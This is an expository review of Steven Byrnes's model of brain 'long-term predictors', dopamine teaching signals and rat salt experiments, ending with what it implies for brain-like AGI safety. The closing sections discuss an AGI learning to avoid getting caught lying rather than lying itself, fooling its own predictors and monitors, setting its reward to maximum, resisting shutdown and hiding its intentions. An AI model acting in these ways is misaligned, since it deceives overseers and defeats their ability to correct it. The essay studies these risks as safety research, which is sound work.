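This lag would make the circuit useless when many contexts occur in a row. Byrnes imagines that he is downstairs, feels cold, thinks of his cozy sweater and walks upstairs to put it on. The predictor's output here is a guess at valence, the signal that, in his view, marks a current thought as worth keeping or dropping. The override comes when he puts on the sweater and innate circuits detect warmth and softness. During the 30-second walk, those circuits receive no evidence that anything good is happening, so the predictor's positive guess sets the valence and he keeps walking.

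Thirty seconds contain 100 steps of 0.3 seconds. If each step were a separate context, the output at the bottom of the stairs would stay at exactly 0 for the first 100 trips and take 199 trips to reach 5. A holiday planned a month ahead would involve about ten million steps.

Byrnes's solution relies on the thought "I'm going to put on my sweater," which stays active from the bottom of the stairs to the moment the sweater goes on. The neurons that represent it are among the predictor's context lines, so part of the context stays the same throughout the trip. Suppose that the output is the sum of two weights, one for this thought and one for the current place, and that each takes half of every correction. The first override should raise the output from 0 to 5, so each weight rises by 2.5. On the second trip, the output is already 2.5 at the bottom of the stairs, where the thought is active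 but the place is different, whereas without the shared thought this would take well over a hundred trips.

Some lag remains, because the places near the drawer also gain weight and the weight on the stairs has to catch up. The solution also requires the cortex to hold a thought long enough, so much of the work of predicting minutes ahead happens outside the predictor. The ramping inputs that Garcia-Garcia and colleagues found in the mouse cerebellum could play a similar role.

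### The next override or the sum of rewards

Defer-to-predictor mode is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction learns from the one that follows it. In the textbook version, the update is

$$V(t)\leftarrow V(t)+\alpha\,[\,r(t+1)+\gamma V(t+1)-V(t)\,],$$

where $V$ is the predicted value, $r$ the reward, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. The textbook adds the reward to the next prediction, so value comes to equal the expected sum of all future rewards. Byrnes's switch replaces the next prediction with the reward whenever one arrives, so value comes to equal the expected next override.

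The two versions often agree. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo received a single reward at the end of each game, so the next reward was also the sum. The versions differ when rewards continue over time. If a stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second for either 20 or 40 seconds, the value just before the pain starts is −1 in both cases under the switch, but −20 or −40 under an undiscounted sum.

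Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the switch, because he doesn't find 40 seconds of toe pain twice as bad as 20, and five minutes later he can't remember which it was. He also cites the peak-end rule, a finding that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. This is evidence about how people remember pain, which may differ from how they choose. Someone offered 20 or 40 seconds of the same pain would surely choose 20. Byrnes also notes that the two versions can imitate each other if the reward can depend on value, so the toe example doesn't settle which one is closer to the brain.

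Byrnes argues that the switch still allows long-term planning. In his example, if a person eats a delicious jelly bean now, a monster will bite his arm off tomorrow. The next override is the pleasant taste, so the switch should favor eating, but the person also thinks about tomorrow, and this thought makes the plan seem bad. This answer works for consequences that come to mind. For those that don't, learning from a sum could still produce caution by linking the taste to the later injury, though only through the same slow chain of steps that made the staircase a problem.

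### Whether the loop could oscillate

In defer-to-predictor mode, a constant output has no error because it matches itself 0.3 seconds later. A reader pointed out that the same is true of any pattern that repeats every 0.3 seconds, such as a sine wave with that period. The loop might therefore behave like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, and the reader wondered whether epileptic seizures were an example.

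Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero but doubted the oscillation would occur. If the context is constant, the output can change only when the synapses do, and he assumed they change too slowly to produce a rapid rhythm. People also don't get goosebumps, lose them and get them back within 0.3 seconds. Seizures can start in many areas, including some he doesn't think make this kind of prediction.

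The reader replied that a neuron can fire rhythmically on constant input, and that slow learning doesn't fit people's ability to learn from one or two events. Byrnes suggested that a brief event could mark a synapse for a change that happens later. He has the better argument as long as the output depends only on the context, because learning wouldn't start an oscillation when the error is zero, and a steady override would correct one. His argument doesn't cover a predictor with its own internal timing, which the cerebellum's Purkinje cells seem to have, but he thinks the forebrain's predictors are built differently. A simulation would help, but Byrnes hasn't made one and says he is only running the algorithm in his head.

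### Revisions, 2024 to 2026

Byrnes has kept the basic loop from the first version but changed much of the material around it. In July 2024 he removed a long discussion of neuroanatomy, much of which he had come to consider wrong. He also redrew the diagrams, added the sweater example, and replaced the label "Will lead to reward?" with "Valence guess". In January 2026, after criticism from Eli Tyre, he added an explanation of what each mode trains the predictor to do. In May he rewrote the comparison with reinforcement learning after criticism from Rif A. Saurous.

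The June 2026 revision added pauses in learning. Suppose a student considers taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later her phone reminds her of an appointment. Ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning would use the valence of the unrelated appointment to judge the square-root idea. Byrnes proposes that the learning rate briefly drops to zero at such moments, and he calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". The pauses also let a person leave a half-finished plan and return to it later without having learned that it was bad. He attributes them to a type of striatal neuron that briefly stops firing when something catches an animal's attention.

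### The proposed anatomy

In Byrnes's current account, the predictors are mostly neurons in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, and in related areas, including part of the amygdala. As in his 2021 post, dopamine carries the teaching signals. Most of the striatum predicts valence. Smaller areas hold dozens to hundreds of "visceral" predictors for reactions such as goosebumps, freezing and the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Byrnes calls all these predictors Thought Assessors because they send the Steering Subsystem signals about what a current thought implies. The genome fixes each group's output and teaching signal, while experience determines what triggers the output. He still lacks very solid evidence for this.

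In *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors* (2023), Lischinsky, Yin and colleagues studied two groups of cells in the mouse amygdala that come from different embryonic lineages. The groups made up about 10% and 28% of the cells in the region, and only 1.8% of the labelled cells belonged to both. The researchers held male mice still and showed them anaesthetised males, females and pups, as well as an object. The smaller group responded only to adult males, while the larger responded to all the animals and most strongly to females. The smaller group was also necessary for fighting between males. The two groups of cells had different connections.

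Byrnes cites this study because it shows that the genome can build neighbouring amygdala groups with different wiring. But the mice had met only their mothers and littermates, so the preference for adult males probably wasn't learned. The responses became more refined with adult social experience, but Lischinsky and colleagues conclude that development hardwires the aggression circuit. These cells look more like part of the Steering Subsystem than like predictors that learn from scratch. Byrnes counts only part of the amygdala as predictors, so the study doesn't refute him, but it gives little support to the half of his claim about learning.

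He also cites anatomists who describe the outputs of these areas as a tangle running in every direction. Hundreds of small groups with different targets would produce such a tangle, but so would many other arrangements.

### Dopamine neurons that respond to unpleasant events

Verharen, Zhu and Lammel (2020), in *Aversion hot spots in the dopamine system*, review evidence that some dopamine neurons fire more at unpleasant events. If dopamine were only a reward signal, a painful shock should make these neurons fire less. Dopamine neurons that train an animal to freeze should fire more, because the animal should already have been freezing when the shock came. The neurons in the review project to the amygdala, the prefrontal cortex, the tail of the striatum and one part of the nucleus accumbens, which lies at the bottom of the striatum. Byrnes places visceral predictors in most of these areas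 but explains the tail of the striatum differently.

de Jong, Afjei and colleagues (2019), in *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for Encoding Aversive Stimuli*, recorded dopamine activity in several parts of the accumbens at once. In the lower inner part it rose at unexpected unpleasant events and at cues that predicted them, while according to Verharen and colleagues dopamine release fell in other parts. The review also describes a 2018 experiment in which dopamine reached the central amygdala after a foot shock and helped its synapses change. As the animals learned, the response shifted from the shock to the tone that came before it.

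That shift fits the long-term predictor well. When the tone starts, the predictor's output jumps. In defer-to-predictor mode, the new output is the target for the old one, so the tone produces an error. The same kind of response to a cue was hard to reconcile with purely supervised learning in the cerebellum.

There is much less evidence for dozens of separate teachers. The dopamine neurons in the lower inner region that de Jong and colleagues studied also respond to unexpected rewards, so they may just mark events as important. *Presynaptic Mu Opioid Receptors Suppress the Functional Connectivity of Ventral Tegmental Area* traces inputs to dopamine neurons linked to aversion and pain in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region. Some come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes expects teaching signals to begin. But the excitatory inputs from the three regions studied reach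 largely the same dopamine neurons, whereas teachers for different reactions should have at least partly separate inputs.

### The closest published model

Byrnes once cited a 2019 experiment as evidence for diverse dopamine teaching signals. Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues recorded 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice that ran through a virtual maze and had to turn toward the side where they had seen more towers. During the run, different neurons responded to position, viewing angle or towers on one side, but they responded fairly uniformly to the reward at the end. Daw later corrected Byrnes's reading, and Byrnes removed the argument in July 2024.

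Daw, Witten and colleagues published their own explanation in 2024, as The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts. In their model, each dopamine neuron calculates a prediction error from a few features of the situation:

$$\delta_i(t)=\frac{r(t)}{N}+w_i\,[\gamma\phi_i(t+1)-\phi_i(t)],$$

where $\phi_i$ is the activity of one feature, $w_i$ its learned contribution to value and $N$ the number of features. Before the reward, $r$ is zero and the neurons differ. When the reward comes, all of them receive the same share. The model implies that a neuron tuned to towers on the left should respond more when a new tower adds to the left's lead than when the left is behind, and the recordings showed this. One critic, Joshua Dudman, told The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively.

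Byrnes added a reference to this model in June 2026, calling it an imperfect match for his beliefs about the valence circuit but probably the closest in the literature. It supports the idea of a striatal predictor with dopamine as its teacher. However, all its neurons help to predict one quantity, reward. Daw and colleagues also doubt that dopamine could support many small circuits with separate errors, because a single dopamine axon branches through about a cubic millimetre of striatum, though they allow for different signals in distant regions. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* partly addresses this doubt with a simulation in which broad, unspecific dopamine projections still delivered a usable error with several components, but it does not show that brains use such a scheme.

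### The fruit fly

Byrnes's clearest example of dopamine as a supervisory signal is the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. Kenyon cells carry smell information along parallel fibres to output neurons, which bias the fly toward particular actions. The output neurons' dendrites form separate compartments, each with its own dopamine neurons. A synapse strengthens or weakens depending on whether the Kenyon cell or the dopamine neuron fires first. The fly therefore has the context lines, outputs and teaching signals of Byrnes's model, even though its last common ancestor with mammals lived some 600 million years ago.

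In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) simulated this circuit with 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. They first optimised the other connections, as a stand-in for evolution, and then froze them so that only dopamine could change the Kenyon cells' synapses. Networks without feedback could learn to associate a smell with a reward if that was their only task. They couldn't unlearn the association when the reward stopped coming, or learn to value a second smell because it predicted the first. Networks with feedback learned to do both.

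Both of the harder tasks require an existing prediction to shape the teaching signal, as it does in defer-to-predictor mode. The second smell plays the same role as the earlier context in the two-context example. But the model's individual dopamine neurons responded to mixtures of things rather than each carrying a clean signal for one output, and the reward prediction error appeared only in the activity of the whole population. A circuit can therefore learn in the way Byrnes describes without a separate teaching signal for each prediction.

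### The dispute over what dopamine teaches

Byrnes's loop also depends on dopamine carrying some kind of prediction error or correct answer, which several neuroscientists doubt. Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a burst of dopamine marks an event as meaningful and prompts the animal to look back for its cause. The Transmitter reports that in 11 tests their model predicted dopamine release better than the classic reward prediction error did. Joe Paton's group repeated the tests and found that prediction-error models with suitable settings could explain most of the data. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues also defend a broader version of the prediction-error theory but concede that the original was probably too simple.

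More recent work supports temporal-difference learning. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) discusses experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues, who varied how reliably a cue predicted a reward. Dopamine responses followed errors calculated from what the animals believed was happening. This fits Byrnes's account of the sweater, in which the predictor learns from a thought as well as from the senses. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine* describes a Northwestern University study in which dopamine in the lower inner accumbens responded early in training, as animals learned to avoid danger. A teaching signal should be strongest at that stage, because the predictor is still making mistakes.

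Dopamine may also drive learning that doesn't correspond to any innate reaction. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (2025) reviews dopamine's role in learning associations that don't involve value, such as a link between two neutral stimuli. A reader had raised with Byrnes an experiment in which blocking dopamine weakened such a link. He replied that dopamine can't supply the correct answer here, since the brain has far more learned concepts than separate dopamine signals. He suggested that dopamine might instead let the cortex's decision-making areas store a new sequence only when things have gone better than expected.

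## What the model implies for motivation in brain-like AGI, 2022 to 2026

Byrnes builds his theory of motivation by placing many of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, between the cortex and the innate circuits of the Steering Subsystem. At any moment the cortex settles on one thought, which in his broad sense includes what a person is seeing, remembering, planning and doing. The Thought Assessors then score the thought, one for a sweet taste, one for goosebumps, one for crying and several for valence. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with its own signals, such as pain and hunger, and sets the actual valence. If it is positive, the thought persists and can trigger movements, but if it is negative, another thought replaces it.

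Plans therefore compete one after another. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and the plan with the higher valence survives. Byrnes doubts that the cortex could hold both at once, because they would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. He cites recordings from the hippocampus suggesting that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines first one path and then the other.

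### Wanting a cake

Byrnes's main example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, that he ate once and has wanted again ever since. Just before the first bite, his predictors signalled only mild pleasure. Then the taste reached his brainstem, where innate circuits responded with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive valence. Each response also served as a teaching signal. He was thinking about eating the cake at the time, so each predictor learned to give more weight to the neurons that represented that thought. The innate circuits still can't recognise prinsesstårta, but the thought of eating it now produces a high valence guess, which they normally adopt.

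So far this explains only why he daydreams about cake. To get some, he has to move from an idle thought to a possible plan, then to a decision, then to lifting a forkful to his mouth. Byrnes thinks predictors learn early in life that idle thoughts often come just before plans, and plans before the real thing. Valence therefore rises with each step toward the cake, and the more serious thought displaces the idle one.

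A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map would, even though looking up the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the predictors can learn to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote the explanation so that it no longer depends on what this signal is. The reply is reasonable, but it makes an important part of planning depend on a signal nobody has identified.

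Valence mostly determines the choice in this example, but other predictions matter when the body's state changes. Suppose Byrnes feels nauseous when he goes to order a cake for next week. One predictor signals that the plan leads to eating. The innate circuits combine this signal with the nausea and lower the valence, so ordering feels unpleasant. He may order the cake anyway if the valence guess is strong enough, or if he thinks of himself as someone who plans sensibly, which is a different thought with different scores.

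### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The best-known evidence that animals need more than a single learned value comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. One lever predicted a squirt of 9% salt water into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. The second predicted sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

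The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels recovered, the salt lever lost most of its appeal, although the rats hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the test day.

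A single learned value can't explain this, because every experience with the salt lever had been bad. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the lever triggers the same prediction of salt before and after the injection. When the body lacks salt, the innate circuits respond to that prediction with positive valence, overriding the valence predictor's negative guess.

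Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a factor $\kappa$ that represents the current state of the brain and turns the learned value $r$ into $r+\log\kappa$. For example, if $r=-2$ and $\log\kappa=5$, the salt lever's value becomes 3. But the same factor would raise the control lever's value from 0 to 5, and the rats continued to ignore that lever. So $\kappa$ must act only on cues for salt, and the brain must be able to identify those cues without relying on their value. Robinson and Berridge say that the rats used a remembered link between the lever and the salty taste, so their explanation depends on something like Byrnes's salt prediction.

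Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, attribute that link to an internal model of which events follow which. The lever brings the taste to mind, and the brain evaluates the taste based on the animal's current state. In Byrnes's account, this can happen immediately only for outcomes that have their own innate signal. An experiment using an outcome without such a signal could distinguish the two accounts, but the salt experiment doesn't, because salt has one.

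Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a more distinct rival. They suggest that the brain learns a separate long-run value $V_i$ for each type of reward, such as food or water, and adds these up according to current needs:

$$V(x)=\sum_i m_i V_i(x).$$

Here $x$ is the situation and $m_i$ the current need for reward $i$. If the weight on salt changes from negative to positive, the lever becomes attractive at once. In support, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to the values of juice and banana. The sample is small, but Byrnes's model would also lead one to expect separate errors for separate rewards.

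In the reward-bases model, the value of every type of reward can extend far ahead in time, whereas Byrnes thinks that only valence does and that the other predictions fade within seconds. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt water came the moment it retracted, so the prediction had to span almost no delay.

Byrnes supports this with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. In another experiment, rats that had learned to get food while hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but didn't open the flap to the food, so the change in hunger affected only the last step before eating.

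Millidge and colleagues could explain the thirsty rats with a refinement of their model, in which animals learn little about rewards they don't currently need. Hungry rats would then have learned little about the water. This refinement fits the salt experiment less easily, because those rats didn't need salt during training either.

An older experiment by Dickinson supports Byrnes's view about delay. Rats could reach salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for one group and the plain-water door for the other. When the researchers deprived both groups of salt, the rats in each group pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes concludes that the rats linked salt to the cage and not to the lever, because too much time passed between pressing the lever and drinking. On his account, the cage excited them, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing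 to do.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that some human bodily predictions extend further than he had suggested, because the mere idea of a food that once made someone sick can nauseate them. He also concedes that the salt experiment may have a simpler explanation. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, so their valence predictors might have learned the rule already. He thinks this less likely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

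### What a designer would have to specify

For engineers, the salt rats suggest a way to connect simple code to learned concepts. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, gives laughter as an example in an essay for Asterisk. Innate circuits may trigger laughter when a baby senses slight danger but is basically safe, as during tickling. A predictor trained on that response can later trigger it for a joke, because the joke activates some of the concepts that preceded earlier laughter.

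An AGI's engineers could likewise write the code for an innate signal without knowing where the AGI will store "honesty" or "friend". To make it dislike lying, they would need a signal for lying, a predictor trained on that signal, and a rule that lowers valence when the predictor's output is high. They would also need a reliable way to detect at least some lies. Code can't do this directly, so human reviewers might supply the labels.

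The override rules matter as much as the labels. Suppose the AGI tells 100 lies during training, and reviewers check and label 20 of them. If a missing label counts as evidence that the AGI was honest, the other 80 lies train the predictor toward an output of 0 for lying. If the AGI can't tell which statements reviewers will check, the predictor's output for lying ends up at 0.2, or about 0.7 if the predictor learns nine times faster from a label than from its absence. If the AGI can tell, it learns to dislike getting caught, because the output ends up near 1 for lies that reviewers check and near 0 for lies they don't.

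The engineers could instead pause learning after every unchecked statement, much as Byrnes's 2026 revision pauses it after an interruption. The dislike of checked lies might then extend to unchecked ones, since both involve lying. But it might not, because the 20 labelled cases fit both concepts equally well.

### How predictors can go wrong

Human predictors sometimes credit the wrong concept. Byrnes cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with the flu. One of his readers has a brother who has hated mushrooms ever since he ate some as a child and then got carsick on winding roads. By default, the predictor credits whatever thought is active. The first concept that predicts well tends to keep the credit, because it leaves no error from which the predictor could learn to use a better one.

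Engineers can reduce such mistakes by limiting a predictor's context lines. Rats easily learn to link a sound with a shock and a taste with nausea, but not the other way round. Byrnes suggests that the nausea predictor may receive signals about taste but not sound. Limiting the context lines helps when the relevant information comes from a known part of the system. It wouldn't help a predictor separate lying from getting caught, since both are learned concepts and the engineers don't know where either is stored.

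New situations are a further difficulty. Rats that had drunk plain water when thirsty seemed to treat weak sugar water as water but strong sugar water as something new. A designer would have trouble predicting where an AGI would draw a similar line between a white lie and a misleading silence. The AGI will also keep learning after training. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes compares training to childhood and argues that years in the real world will largely replace the habits an AGI acquired in training. If he is right, the signals that still operate after release matter more than carefully chosen early lessons.

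The planner can also exploit the predictors. People watching a horror film know they are safe, but they choose it because it triggers their fear predictors. Byrnes can bring himself close to tears by imagining kittens in the cold rain. In both cases, the cortex finds an input that triggers the response without the event the response is for. An AGI that valued human happiness through such a predictor might prefer realistic films of happy people to real happy people.

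A capable AGI might also edit its predictors directly, or set its own reward to the maximum. Byrnes argues that this would be dangerous as well as useless, because an AGI with such a plan would expect people to shut it down and repair it, so it would first try to stop them. The design problem is hard because the predictors have to learn enough from the reward to acquire good motives, but if they learned to match it perfectly, the AGI would value the reward signal itself.

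### What interpretability can add

Since each predictor's output has a fixed meaning, engineers could read it while the AGI runs. They could train a separate predictor for each drive, such as curiosity or concern for others, and see which drive makes a plan attractive. This would work even if they didn't understand the plan, or if ten intermediate goals separated it from the drive. If the code combined the drives as a weighted sum, they could also change the weights and immediately alter the AGI's long-term plans, just as nausea immediately makes a plan to eat cake unappealing.

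These readings cover only what the engineers thought to measure, and they depend on the same predictors that the planner has a reason to fool. Byrnes warns against relying on the alternative of examining the learned concepts directly. Some knowledge, such as a charming salesperson's many small habits, may be hard to put into words. Engineers would have millions of entries to examine, and the entries would keep changing. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check them could lose to one that didn't. He still supports interpretability research as one part of a plan.

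### Why Byrnes gives priority to reward functions

A monitor can show that an AGI has bad motives, but engineers still need to know how to produce good ones. Byrnes thinks good motives come mainly from the reward function, the code that serves the same function as the Steering Subsystem's innate drives. He notes that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, would act at random forever, rather than start to fight for justice, if its reward were always zero.

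Most reward functions also have loopholes. Byrnes argues that engineers can't train a system to find clever solutions without also training it to find clever ways around its instructions. Today, engineers notice the problem, turn the system off and change the reward. He expects this to stop working once an AGI can anticipate their response and hide its intentions.

He therefore called for a new research area in his 2025 post *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. In the companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he asked which reward functions would produce agents that aren't ruthless, and pointed to human social instincts as apparent proof that such functions exist. When he revised his series in January 2026, he gave this research four stars out of five, or five if it focuses on safety. A few ideas already exist, such as rewards for curiosity, but he wants dozens more.

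Human instincts are only partly a good model for AGI, since they also produce spite and competition for status, and nobody knows in detail how they work. Byrnes is still revising his account, and in 2026 he renamed the innate signal that marks thoughts about another person the "social attention reflex", comparing it to the startle reflex. He also says that innate reward can depend on any of the predictors except the one for valence. This makes learned concepts part of the reward function, so an error in a disgust predictor, for instance, could change what counts as rewarding.

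### Marblestone's support and its limits

Marblestone calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis" and agrees that it could help with AI alignment. He cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its detailed instructions there. But this variety could also serve reflexes that play no part in learning. His songbird example fits the theory more closely. A young bird stores a memory of its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons respond to how well each note matches that memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Reward here depends on something learned and on the situation, as Byrnes's model requires.

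Marblestone also says the theory is "far from validated in its details" and testing it might take many years and large brain-mapping projects. Even a full understanding of how human brains acquire their motives might not show how to control a superintelligence.

### The objection from language models

Marblestone acknowledges a more basic objection. Many AI researchers expect large language models to reach general intelligence without a Steering Subsystem or continual learning. If they are right, he writes, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety.

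Byrnes replies that language models get most of their ability from imitating people, which helps them follow instructions sensibly but keeps them from figuring out things far beyond what people already know. He expects the field to return to agents trained by reinforcement learning, as do Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Silver. In January 2026 he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help. When a commenter pointed to their progress in mathematics, he answered that the system involved had relied on a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

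Byrnes also argued that even a top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, wouldn't show superintelligence, because building a company takes more than book knowledge. But an argument based on what language models can't yet do gets weaker as they improve at long projects.

Byrnes also replies that brain-like AGI is "a threat model, not a plan", meaning that it is one way AGI might arrive and that someone should prepare for it. That justifies the research however capable language models become, even if they reach AGI first. The predictor model itself doesn't apply to language models, since they have no innate circuits to supply its teaching signals. But his warnings about loopholes in reward functions apply to any system that developers train by reinforcement learning, including a language model.
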